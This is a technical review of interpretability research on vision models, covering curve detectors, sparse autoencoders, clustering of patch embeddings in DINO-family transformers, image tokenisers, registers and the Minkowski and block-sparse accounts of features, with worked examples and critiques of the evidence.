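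In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to re-examine the original curve units. Some of the features the autoencoders learned in layer mixed3b closely matched the known units, and others responded to curves at angles between those the known units covered. The network therefore had information about those angles, but in combinations of units that the earlier study had not examined.

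Gorton also broke down one of the double curve units. It contributed mainly to three atoms, one for each of its two angles and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. The atom that responded to both angles became weaker, and the single-angle atoms became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the result depends on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents selected examples rather than a systematic count.

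In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied the method to later layers of InceptionV1, each of which has parallel branches that use filters of different sizes. Many atoms responded to parts of animals or to animals in a particular pose, such as facing left or right. In one layer, roughly 40 to 60% of the weight of the animal-part atoms fell on units in a single branch. These directions were spread over many units, but less evenly across the layer than a random direction would be. Bozoukov's evidence also consists of examples.

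The autoencoder may have divided a continuous circle of curve angles into separate atoms, as with the days of the week. The atoms in the gaps therefore do not show that the network has a fixed number of curve detectors, some of which earlier researchers had missed. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) adds that dividing a continuous feature this way may leave fewer atoms for rarer features, so a larger dictionary could keep adding curve angles and still miss less common features.

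*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tested another description of the same curves, in which each feature is a block of several directions that become active together. One feature can therefore occupy a plane or a larger space. The original units and ordinary autoencoder atoms both divided the full 360 degrees into separate pieces, but a single block stayed active at every angle and rebuilt the whole shape.

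Position within the block depends on the curve's angle. As the angle changes, the position traces a shape more complex than a circle, with some components going through two or more cycles while the curve makes one full turn. A component with two cycles has the same value for curves facing opposite ways, so other components are needed to distinguish them. In this description, the name "curve" fits the block, and the angle is a continuous position inside it.

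## Object parts found by clustering patch embeddings

InceptionV1 builds its car detector over many layers. A vision transformer also does most of its computation after the first step, which only turns the pixels of each patch into an input embedding. In later layers, patches that show the same part of an object, such as a wheel or an ear, often have similar embeddings even when they come from different photographs. Researchers find these groups with clustering methods, but these methods return groups even when the embeddings have no natural ones.

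### What the patch projection computes

A learned matrix turns a patch's pixels into its input embedding. Each column of the matrix is a filter the size of the patch, and the dot product of that filter with the pixels gives one coordinate of the embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the patterns that these filters share in a network with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They described the main patterns as plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch. Each filter is a mixture of these patterns, so a single coordinate need not match any one of them.

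Some of this structure comes from photographs rather than from the task. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) applies the same analysis to the raw pixels of 3.1 million small patches of photographs. Two of the main components are colour dimensions, and the colours of AlexNet's first-layer filters largely follow them.

The filters also depend on the network and its training. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) shows the patch filters of a network that processes patches with convolutions instead of attention. Some look like Gabor filters, colour blobs or rough edge detectors, and others look like noise. Nordström (2025) notes in *Quick ViTs* that the filters of DINOv2 and DeiT III, two vision transformers with different training methods, look qualitatively different.

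No choice of filters could make this step a wheel detector, because a dot product can't be positive for both a pattern and its negative. Suppose white pixels count as 1, black as −1 and mid-grey as 0. If a direction's dot product with a black tyre on a white background is 3, its dot product with a white tyre on a black background is −3, so any positive threshold that accepts the first wheel rejects the second. Most wheels are also larger than a patch, so each patch contains only a piece of the wheel. For example, a wheel 64 pixels wide covers about four 16-pixel patches in each direction.

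Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the position vectors, which the network adds to the patch embeddings, are more similar for patches that are closer together or in the same row or column. An input embedding therefore describes colours, local texture and a place in the image, and attention then has to combine the pieces of a wheel.

### How clustering finds parts

In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, Amir and colleagues (2021) studied DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. It learns to produce matching outputs for two distorted versions of the same photograph.

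Amir and colleagues saw that patch embeddings in DINO's early layers mostly reflected position. In deeper layers, position mattered less, and dog patches separated from background patches. This order differs from that of convolutional networks, which are known for detecting edges and textures first and objects later. The comparison rests on colour maps of the main components for 18 animal images, so it is suggestive rather than precise.

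To find matching parts in a set of photographs, they used this procedure:

1. Run every photograph through the network and collect one vector for each patch from a late layer.
2. Put the vectors from all the photographs together and divide them into groups with k-means.
3. Keep the groups that receive the most attention from the network's summary token in most of the photographs, and discard the rest as background.
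4. Run k-means again on the remaining vectors, with $k$ set to the number of parts wanted.
5. Colour each patch by its group and smooth the boundaries.

K-means starts with $k$ points called centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance from the vectors to their centres:

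$$E = \sum_i \lVert h_i - c_{z(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is a patch vector and $c_{z(i)}$ is the centre of its group. The researchers used keys rather than embeddings. Attention computes a key by multiplying an embedding by a learned matrix. On a test of finding objects shared by several photographs, keys scored 79.5 and embeddings 69.2, where 100 means perfect overlap with the labelled objects.

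On 1,500 photographs of animal faces, with $k = 10$, one group covered the ears of different species, another the foreheads, and another the whiskers. In a photograph of a bicycle and one of a unicycle, the method matched tyres with tyres, spokes with spokes and saddle with saddle. K-means put the tyres and spokes in separate groups, although a person might have called the two together a wheel.

Amir and colleagues also tested the method on about 5,000 photographs of birds with labelled landmarks. They set $k$ to 4 and used the four groups to predict where the landmarks were. The table compares their method with an earlier one that used no labels and with one trained on outlines of the birds. The last column is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the groups agree with human part labels. It is about 0 for random groups and 100 for groups that match the labels exactly.

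| Method | Landmark error on three test sets | Agreement with part labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without labels | 22.4, 21.6, 22.0 | 14.3 |
| K-means on DINO | 17.1, 14.7, 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Method trained with bird outlines | 11.3, 15.0, 10.6 | 21.0 |

K-means on DINO scores 19.2 out of 100 for agreement with the human labels, which is low but close to the score of the method trained with outlines. A perfect score would require the same number of parts as in the human labels, so using four groups may account for some of the shortfall.

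A second test compares patches without grouping them. Given a labelled point in one photograph, such as an animal's eye, the program finds the most similar patch in another photograph. A match counts as correct if its distance from the right point is at most a tenth of the image's longer side. Matches using single keys from a late middle layer were correct 52% of the time, compared with 47% for keys from the last layer and 61% for a network trained on matched points. This test gives better evidence that DINO represents corresponding parts similarly than the coloured groups do, because it doesn't require choosing $k$.

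The grouping by part depends on training. Amir and colleagues compared DINO with a network of the same design trained on the same photographs with category labels. They plotted the keys from 50 photographs of five kinds of animal. DINO's keys grouped mainly by body part across species, whereas the other network's keys grouped mainly by species.

### iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3

Later networks of this family also learn from individual patches. In *iBOT*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021) hid some patches and trained a network to predict another copy's output for each hidden patch. The output is a probability for each of 8,192 unnamed categories that form during training. They report patterns at the level of object parts, though nobody had labelled any parts. They trained on the full set of probabilities instead of the single most likely category because a patch, unlike a word, is often ambiguous.

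*DINOv2* (2023) presents part-like structure as directions rather than clusters. It applied principal component analysis to patch embeddings and coloured each patch by its components. Discarding patches with a negative score on the first component removed the background. The next components matched parts of objects across images of the same category, despite changes in pose and style. A separate experiment matched individual patches between images. The matches held up between photographs and drawings and, in the example of an elephant, across a large change of pose.

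The first principal component is a direction with a threshold, and "object or background" is a reasonable label for it. The evidence for directions that encode object parts is weaker, because principal components depend on the images used to compute them. A component that separates an elephant's trunk from its legs in one set of pictures may not separate anything nameable in pictures of cars.

*DINOv3* (2025) extends this line of work by testing frozen patch embeddings on a wider range of tasks. Besides colour maps, it covers dividing an image into labelled regions, estimating depth, matching points between images, discovering objects and tracking them through video. These tests measure how useful the embeddings are at each location. None compares clusters with labelled parts, so they don't show whether parts form separate groups.

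### Twelve evenly spaced patches

K-means returns $k$ groups for any data with at least $k$ different points. For example, twelve patches along a bird, from head to body, might have embeddings that differ in only one coordinate, whose values are the whole numbers from 0 to 11 in order. These values are evenly spaced, but k-means with $k = 3$ still returns 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11, which someone could reasonably label "head", "neck" and "body".

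By contrast, twelve patches with values 0–3, 10–13 and 20–23 would form three groups. The table shows the smallest total squared distance k-means can reach in each case.

| Number of groups | Evenly spaced patches | Patches in three real groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 815 |
| 2 | 35 | 215 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 |

With three groups, the error is 15 in both cases, so tight groups don't prove that the groups are real. The elbow method, a common way to choose $k$, picks the point after which adding groups reduces the error much less. For the real groups, the third group reduces the error by 200 and the fourth by only 4, so the method correctly gives three. For the evenly spaced patches, the second group reduces it by 108 and the third by 20, so the method gives two parts where there are none. Amir and colleagues used the elbow method to separate objects from the background, and set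 the number of parts by hand.

The most direct way to tell the two cases apart is to look for gaps between groups. Among the evenly spaced patches, neighbouring groups are 1 apart, the same distance as neighbours within a group, whereas the real groups are 7 apart. In real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, one could check whether few patches lie near the boundary between two centres.

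It also helps to change $k$ and see which boundaries stay in place. With four groups instead of three, every boundary between the evenly spaced patches moves, from 3|4 and 7|8 to 2|3, 5|6 and 8|9. The patches that form real groups keep both old boundaries, and one group splits in two. The published bird scores are all for $k = 4$, so they don't show whether the parts would keep their boundaries at other values of $k$. For small sets of photographs, Amir and colleagues added randomly cropped and mirrored copies to make the clustering more stable.

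High agreement with human labels shows that the embeddings track differences that people care about. It can support the name of a group, but it doesn't show that the group is discrete. If people had labelled the evenly spaced patches as head, neck and body, with the same boundaries that k-means found, the clusters would match the labels perfectly even though the embeddings have no gaps.

### A group without a direction

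Even a real group may not correspond to a direction. K-means assigns a patch to centre $a$ rather than centre $b$ if

$$(a - b) \cdot h > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2\right)$$

so choosing between two groups takes one direction, $a - b$, and one threshold. Choosing a group over all the others can take up to $k - 1$ such comparisons. In the bird example, the centres are 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5, and a patch belongs to the neck if its value is above 3.5 and below 7.5. A threshold on the single coordinate can pick out the head or the body, but no single threshold picks out the neck.

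With more dimensions, the neck patches might also differ from the others in some way that head and body patches do not, and a direction could then separate them. Testing this would require a linear probe trained on neck patches, because the coloured maps show only which cluster centre is nearest to each patch.

### Images written in a fixed list of codes

Some systems, called image tokenisers, make patches discrete by design. They convert an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, so that a language model can read or produce images as it does text. In a common design, a network computes a vector for each patch, and the tokeniser replaces it with the closest vector in a learned list called a codebook, just as k-means assigns each point to its nearest centre. A second network rebuilds the image from the codes, and training adjusts both networks and the codebook so that the rebuilt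 image resembles the original.

A patch code is therefore discrete in that it comes from a finite list. If codes were like words, there might be one for "wheel". *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five tokenisers, whose codebooks had between 1,024 and 16,384 codes. It used about 10,000 images with labels for whole objects, parts and sub-parts, and counted how often each code appeared in an image with each label.

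They report two main measures. Purity is the probability of the most likely label given a code, averaged over codes. The other measure is the share of uncertainty about the label that knowing the code removes:

$$1 - \frac{H(y \mid z)}{H(y)}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $y$, and $H(y \mid z)$ is what remains once the code $z$ is known. The table gives the range over the five tokenisers.

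| | Whole objects | Parts | Sub-parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 2.3–4.4% | 4.2–7.0% | 1.5–3.7% |
| Uncertainty removed | 0.9–13.7% | 0.1–4.5% | 0.4–13.3% |

Chan and colleagues conclude that codes mostly represent parts because purity is highest for parts, but their numbers don't support this. Purity also depends on the number of labels. A random guess would be right 2.9% of the time among the 34 part labels and 0.5% of the time among the 203 sub-part labels. Relative to chance, the codes do better on sub-parts than on parts. The measure of uncertainty removed accounts for such differences, and it is lowest for parts in every tokeniser.

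They are not strong evidence against it either, because the labels apply to whole images. A code counts as occurring with "wheel" if it appears anywhere in a photograph that contains a wheel, even if it appears only in the sky. If every photograph of a car had labels for the same four parts, a code that appeared only on wheels would occur equally often with all four labels, and its purity would be 25%. Comparing codes with labelled regions, as Network Dissection does for units, would be a fairer test.

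Other results in the same paper also suggest that codes are unlike words. Nearly every code appears within the first 100 images, and tokenisers use their codes much more evenly than languages use words. A standard compression method that gives common items shorter encodings shortened text by about 35% but image codes by only about 3%. For a given part, the most common code accounted for less than 0.5% of the codes in images with that part, so if a tokeniser has codes for wheels, it probably has many.

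One reason is that a code trained to rebuild an image has to preserve lighting, colour and sharpness as well as content. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) uses this to measure image quality, because the frequencies of certain codes shift predictably as noise increases. *UniCode²* (2025) says that codes trained for reconstruction often match meaning poorly, and that newer codebooks add training terms to correct this. The iBOT paper had already found that the codes in BEiT, an earlier system, captured mostly low-level detail.

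Such additional terms can make individual codebook entries easier to name. *OpenGaFF* (2026) examines codebooks for three-dimensional scenes rather than photographs. In a scene of small figurines, one entry of a comparison codebook responded to a red apple, a green apple and parts of the background. With OpenGaFF's method, one entry responded to the red apple and another to a green toy chair. One term in the training objective controls how specific the entries become, so their clear labels partly result from the training method. The published example covers a single scene, so the "red apple" entry may represent only that particular apple.

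Codes can also be useful without individual names. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) reports that the number of bits available matters more for understanding an image than how exactly the codes reproduce the original features. A codebook of 16,384 codes provides 14 bits per patch, so eight such codebooks would provide 112 bits if each patch received one code from each. The paper's system uses several codebooks in parallel and does well even at reading text in documents. In such a system, a patch's meaning may lie in its combination of codes, just as a contextual embedding may combine many directions.

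### Patches that do not describe their own location

Labelling a group of patches by looking at them assumes that each embedding describes what its patch shows. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that this assumption fails for some patches in DINOv2 and several other networks. Most patch embeddings in the largest DINOv2 model had lengths below 100, but about 2% were longer than 150, with few in between. The long embeddings usually belonged to plain background patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They first stood out around layer 15 of 40, appeared only after a third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes.

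The researchers trained linear probes to find out what the long embeddings contain. Some probes predicted a patch's position from its embedding. Others predicted the subject of the whole photograph from a single patch embedding, chosen at random from either the ordinary or the long ones.

| Property to predict | Ordinary patches | Long patches |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
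| Type of aircraft in the photograph | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the photograph | 10.8% | 85.2% |

Long embeddings were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network reuses patches with little useful information to store information about the whole image. Someone who clustered these embeddings and looked at the patches might label the group "empty sky", though an embedding in it could encode the presence of a car elsewhere in the photograph.

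The lengths of the patch embeddings also pass the gap test, which nobody had applied to the part clusters. So the clearest evidence here that patch embeddings form separate groups is about how the network uses a patch rather than which object part the patch shows.

The researchers fixed this by adding registers, extra learned vectors that enter the network alongside the patches but don't represent any location. The network can store global information in them, and users discard them at the end. With registers, the unusually long patch embeddings disappeared. In one test, one register was enough to identify the aircraft in 71% of photographs, about the same as with a long patch embedding. Ordinary patches contained about as much local information as before.

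Cleaner patch embeddings made it easier to find objects without labels. On one collection of photographs, a standard method located an object correctly in 35% of images with DINOv2 and 55% with registers added. For a network trained on image captions, however, the score fell slightly, from 39% to 37%. The original DINO had no long embeddings, so such embeddings can't explain the parts that Amir and colleagues found.

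*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long embeddings to a small number of units that add very large values to them. It moves this effect into an extra token added after training and gets results comparable to those of networks trained with registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares more designs and defines outliers as the longest 2% of embeddings in each model. Every model has outliers by that definition, just as k-means always finds groups, so a further comparison is needed to show whether the outliers behave differently from other embeddings.

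Registers have since become standard in some new designs. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images of a scene together, uses registers to exchange information between the images and keeps them afterwards for other tasks.

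## A 32,000-entry dictionary of DINOv2's patch embeddings

K-means puts each patch in exactly one group, so a patch on the rim of a brown ear has to count as only one of "ear", "brown" or "outline". A sparse autoencoder can give the same patch several atoms at once. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on DINOv2 and examined what its 32,000 atoms respond to. They started from the linear representation hypothesis but eventually proposed a replacement.

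### Building the dictionary

The researchers used a version of DINOv2 whose embeddings have 768 numbers. The model divides an image into 256 patches and adds four registers and a summary token, which makes 261 embeddings per image. For each embedding, the autoencoder selects about eight of its 32,000 atoms and adds them at different strengths. These sums account for more than 88% of the variation in the embeddings.

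Dictionaries trained from different random starts often contain different atoms, as in language models. To make theirs more stable, the researchers required every atom to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. If the real embeddings are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), an atom can be (1, 2), which is 25% of the first, 25% of the second and 50% of the third. It can't be (3, 3), because that would take 75% of the second and 75% of the third. In practice, each atom is a weighted average of 128,000 cluster centres, computed with k-means from 1.4 million photographs.

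The claim that this constraint makes atoms reproducible across runs rests on earlier work. Reproducible atoms are easier to name consistently. But the constraint causes some of the agreement between runs, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the network has these particular features.

### Borders, depth and opposites

To find the atoms that matter for a task, the researchers used a linear probe trained for that task. A probe with weights $w$ scores an embedding $h$ by the dot product $w \cdot h$. Since $h$ is approximately a sum of atoms $d_i$ at strengths $f_i$, the score splits into one part per atom:

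$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

An atom's importance is its average strength multiplied by the dot product $w \cdot d_i$. An atom with an average strength of 0.2 and a dot product of 3 has an importance of 0.6. One with a dot product of 10 but an average strength of 0.01 has an importance of 0.1.

One of the tasks was segmentation, or dividing an image into the objects it shows. The 50 most important atoms for this task were all active along the outlines of objects, such as animal ears, the sides of towers and the spines of sea urchins, so "border" is a better label for them than the name of any object. These atoms were selected by the probe's weights, not for looking like borders. Borders in this sense are also more abstract than the edges that first-layer filters detect, since a Gabor filter responds to the stripes on a shirt as readily as to the shirt's outline.

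For depth, the researchers altered photographs to weaken or preserve particular cues. They blurred small areas to suppress shadows, smoothed textures while keeping outlines, and filtered images to emphasize perspective lines. The 100 most important atoms for judging depth fell into three main groups, according to which alterations affected them:

- converging lines and other signs of perspective
- soft shading and cast shadows
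- abrupt changes from fine texture to smooth areas

Some atoms responded to a mixture of these cues. DINOv2 was trained without depth labels, so it must have learned the cues from flat photographs. The researchers tested the atoms' names by changing the supposed cause and measuring the effect, which is better evidence than a resemblance among the images that activate an atom most.

A few pairs of atoms point in nearly opposite directions and have opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts, vertical and horizontal lines, or left and right. The strengths in this dictionary can't be negative, so each opposite needs its own atom. If "white shirt" is (1, 0) and "black shirt" is (−1, 0), the dictionary describes an embedding at (−0.8, 0) as 0.8 of "black shirt". Both names are accurate, but they label two ends of the same axis.

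### Atoms that describe something elsewhere

For classification, the most important atoms usually included some for objects or their parts. But for many categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three was active on almost every patch except those showing the animal. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They switch off when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors.

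To check what drives these atoms, the researchers made thousands of copies of a photograph, each with random parts hidden. For each location, they averaged an atom's strength over the copies in which that location stayed visible. The averages were highest on the rabbit, although the atom was active around it. "There is a rabbit in this picture, but not here" is therefore a more accurate label for the atom than "grass" or "background", which someone labelling it from its activation map would probably choose.

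Such atoms may matter because the researchers' classifier averages the embeddings of all patches and adds the summary token, so evidence for a rabbit counts equally wherever it is stored. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence helps when something hides part of the animal. This version of DINOv2 has registers, but the Elsewhere atoms show that its ordinary patches still hold information about other parts of the image.

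Hundreds of other atoms are active only on the registers. The researchers found them by using entropy to measure how widely each atom's activity spreads over the 261 positions. The entropy is about 8 bits for an atom equally active everywhere, 2 bits for one equally active on the four registers and nowhere else, and 0 bits for one active only on the summary token. Only one atom was of that last kind. The register atoms respond to motion blur, lighting, lens distortion, artistic style and the bright patterns that water casts. These properties have short names, but they describe the whole photograph rather than any one patch.

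Three atoms are active throughout the dataset, usually weakly. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Names such as "left" fit them well, though they are not on-or-off detectors. The network also represents position differently across layers. Up to layer 8, a linear probe can recover a patch's exact place in the grid. Its accuracy then drops sharply, and by the last layers position varies smoothly within a single plane. A direction that picked out one grid square in an early layer may therefore have no counterpart in the last layers.

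### Atoms that are too similar

Fel and colleagues tested a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which there are many more directions than dimensions, few directions are active at a time, and all are nearly perpendicular to one another. The dictionary meets the first condition by design and the second except for the position atoms, but it does not meet the third.

In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. The atoms started as random directions and became more similar during training. Most pairs remained only weakly similar, but a noticeable share formed tight clusters. The 100 most important atoms for each task were also more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms.

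The overlap could have several causes. The researchers point out that embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, so an autoencoder that tries to reduce its total error will place more atoms along the directions that vary most. Requiring atoms to be averages of real embeddings may also contribute, because the averages keep whatever those embeddings have in common. We would also expect overlap if several atoms each covered part of one continuous feature, as in the weekday circle. How often two atoms are active together explains only 8% of the variation in how similar they are (a correlation of 0.28).

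The names in this dictionary describe combinations of many units, whereas each curve detector in InceptionV1 is a single unit. On a scale where an atom made of one unit scores 1 and a random direction scores about 0.2, the atoms scored only slightly above random.

### Sums of mixtures

The researchers then examined the patches of one image at a time, without the dictionary. A few principal components explained most of the variation among the patches. When they coloured each patch by its components, the colours changed smoothly across the image, even with the directions that encode position removed.

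They propose that an embedding is a sum of mixtures. Each mixture combines a few reference points, called archetypes, that belong to the same group, such as animals, colours or textures:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $S$ is the small set of groups in use, $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in group $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is its share of the mixture. This is the Minkowski representation hypothesis, named after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one region to every point of another.

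Suppose a made-up patch is 70% rabbit and 30% cat in animal content, and 90% brown and 10% white in colour. The animal archetypes are (6, 0) for rabbit and (0, 4) for cat, and the colour archetypes are (1, 2) for brown and (−1, 2) for white. The animal part is 0.7 × (6, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 4) = (4.2, 1.2). The colour part is 0.9 × (1, 2) + 0.1 × (−1, 2) = (0.8, 2). The embedding is their sum, (5, 3.2).

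The practical difference appears when someone tries to make the patch more rabbit-like by moving it along the direction from cat to rabbit:

| Shares of rabbit and cat | Animal part | Component along the cat-to-rabbit direction |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | (4.2, 1.2) | 2.83 |
| 100% and 0% | (6, 0) | 4.99 |
| 130% and −30% | (7.8, −1.2) | 7.16 |

If "rabbit" is a direction, the last row is the strongest rabbit. If it is an archetype, the second row already has as much rabbit as an embedding can contain, and the last row lies outside the region of possible mixtures. Fel and colleagues suggest that leaving this region is why steering often stops working, or reverses, at high strengths. On this view, "rabbit" names a point and its surroundings. The archetypes are discrete in that they form a finite list, but their shares in an embedding can take any value from 0 to 1.

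In cognitive science, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had already described concepts in a similar way, as regions in which anything between two members is also a member.

The best theoretical argument comes from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, and each layer adds its heads' outputs together, so its attention update is exactly a sum of mixtures. But the vectors that a head averages differ from image to image, so this does not show that there is a fixed list of archetypes. Each layer also adds the output of a small network, which is not a weighted average of this kind.

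DINOv2's training may encourage mixtures too. It compares each image with one set of 128,000 learned prototypes and each hidden patch with another, and expresses each result as shares that add up to 1.

### The evidence for mixtures

Three experiments fit the hypothesis, though the researchers call them preliminary and note that other structures could produce the same results.

They first drew straight lines between pairs of embeddings. Points on these lines were soon far from any real embedding, while paths that moved between neighbouring embeddings stayed close to the data. Those paths were almost guaranteed to stay close, since they pass through real embeddings. The result for straight lines fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a sum of such regions contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the lines should have stayed inside. The hypothesis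 also allows different patches to use different groups of archetypes, and then the lines can leave the data. But straight lines between points on a curved surface would leave the data too.

In another test, the researchers rebuilt each image's embeddings as mixtures of about ten archetypes. The error was lower than the sparse autoencoder's, even though mixtures are much more constrained. However, this method fits new archetypes to every image, whereas the autoencoder uses the same atoms for all images. Ten well-chosen archetypes may also be enough simply because the patches of one image vary in so few dimensions.

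The archetypes also fell into groups that tended to occur together, as the hypothesis predicts. The joint activity of the 32,000 atoms showed no clear groups of this kind.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, we can't identify the archetypes from one layer's embeddings alone. In the rabbit example, we could subtract (1, 1) from both animals and add it to both colours. Rabbit would then be (5, −1) and brown (2, 3), but every patch would have the same embedding as before. Fel and colleagues prove that there are generally many other ways to split such a sum, and they suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between them. So there is good evidence that these embeddings have smooth, low-dimensional structure, but its division into "animal" and "colour" mixtures remains a conjecture.

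### Blocks of directions

If a concept occupies a region, a dictionary needs entries that each cover more than one direction. *Structuring Sparsity*, the 2026 paper that found the single block for curves in InceptionV1, trains such dictionaries. Thomas Fel worked on both this method and the DINOv2 dictionary.

The method divides the code into blocks and keeps the blocks with the greatest length. Suppose one block has the entries (3, 4) and another has (4.5, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so if only one block can be active, the method keeps both entries of the first. An ordinary TopK autoencoder limited to two entries would keep 4.5 and 4 and drop the 3, which would change the position inside the first block. The method also leaves out the ReLU, so entries can be negative and every position in a block is available.

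The researchers tested this on artificial embeddings, made by adding up points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The best-matching blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape, close to the possible maximum of 99%. An ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered about 53%. This shows that blocks work well when the data consist of such shapes, but it doesn't show that real embeddings consist of them.

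The main example in real embeddings comes from DINOv3. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes a block of directions for arches that works on both viaducts and churches. A patch's position within the block corresponds to its place on the arch, from bottom to top. Another block covers hands holding an object, from wrist to fingertips. "Arch" is a good name for the first block as a whole, but not for any single direction in it.

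They report that most of the 32,000 concepts they found in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions. They measured the number of dimensions with the stable rank, the total variation divided by the variation along the strongest direction. If a block varies by 4, 2, 1 and 1 along four perpendicular directions, its stable rank is 8 / 4 = 2. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, the stable rank rarely exceeded 4.

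This measure doesn't distinguish a two-dimensional concept from two one-dimensional concepts that share a block. A block that grouped size with brightness, for example, could also have a stable rank of 2, even though each property has its own direction. The tests for irreducible features that Engels and colleagues applied to weekdays would help separate these cases. Blocks also differ from the regions in the Minkowski hypothesis because they don't limit how far an embedding can move inside them.

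### Writing labels from captions

The names in the DINOv2 study come mostly from people looking at examples. Scoring labels automatically, as researchers do for language models, would help with 32,000 atoms. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted that method to images by having a model caption each square of a four-by-four grid. Working from these captions, a language model wrote each atom's label based on five images that strongly activate the atom. It then used the label to predict the atom's strengths in ten new images, five of which strongly activate it. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

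The researchers trained three kinds of autoencoder on the patch embeddings of three networks: DINOv2, a standard vision transformer, and SigLIP, which Google trained to match images with text. The matching pursuit design picks one atom at a time and subtracts it before choosing the next. The table gives the range of average scores over three collections of photographs. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

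| Autoencoder | Share of atoms active | DINOv2 | Standard transformer | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 50% | 0.20–0.35 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.25–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.06–0.16 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35–0.43 | 0.28–0.42 | 0.28–0.32 |

All the averages are below 0.5, and the choice of autoencoder affects them more than the choice of network. The scores don't apply directly to the 32,000-atom dictionary, which activates only about 0.025% of its atoms at a time. An atom active on half of all patches would be hard to label with any method.

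To check that the scores reflect the captions, the researchers shuffled the captions among the squares. In one configuration with a ReLU autoencoder on DINOv2, this reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero. They also asked 16 people to label two atoms and predict their strengths. Most people chose "branches" for one atom and "water" for the other, as the language model did. The model then predicted the strengths better than the average person:

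| Atom | Language model | People, on average |
|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| "Water" | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated at 0.62 with people's scores. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The survey shows that the automatic method works on two fairly clear atoms, but not how well it works on typical ones.

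Low scores are hard to interpret because captions lose information. The captioning model was asked only for the textures, shapes and colours in each square, and many of the labels were generic. An Elsewhere atom would probably score badly even if its true label were simple, because the captions for the squares where it is active would describe grass and sky. Atoms that are active only on registers have no square to caption.

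Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with other common measures of interpretability and found that most did not agree, so the ranking of the dictionaries depends on the measure used. The monosemanticity score, for example, measures how similar the images that activate an atom are. Its highest value, 0.106, was for a dictionary whose labels scored only 0.16. The dictionary with the best labels, which scored 0.43, had a monosemanticity score of 0.001.

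### Changing one feature of a bird

A more direct test compares atoms with properties that people have already marked in the images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, with bird photographs labelled for details such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and with everyday scenes labelled for objects. They used embeddings of whole images from DINOv2 and from CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions. Their main results are for CLIP.

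They counted an atom as on if its strength was above zero and compared it with each label using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Suppose images 1 to 6 show a bird with a striped belly. One atom is active in images 1, 2 and 3, so it has three hits and three misses and scores 6 / 9 = 0.67. Another is active in images 4, 5 and 7, so it has two hits, one false alarm and four misses and scores 4 / 9 = 0.44. Counting the label as present when either atom is active gives five hits, one false alarm and one miss, and a score of 10 / 12 = 0.83.

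Small groups of up to three atoms consistently matched the labels better than single atoms. Some concepts with one human name are therefore split over several entries, as in language models. Even these groups scored well below a linear probe trained on the same embeddings, so CLIP's embeddings contain more information about the birds than can be found in the dictionaries' separate atoms.

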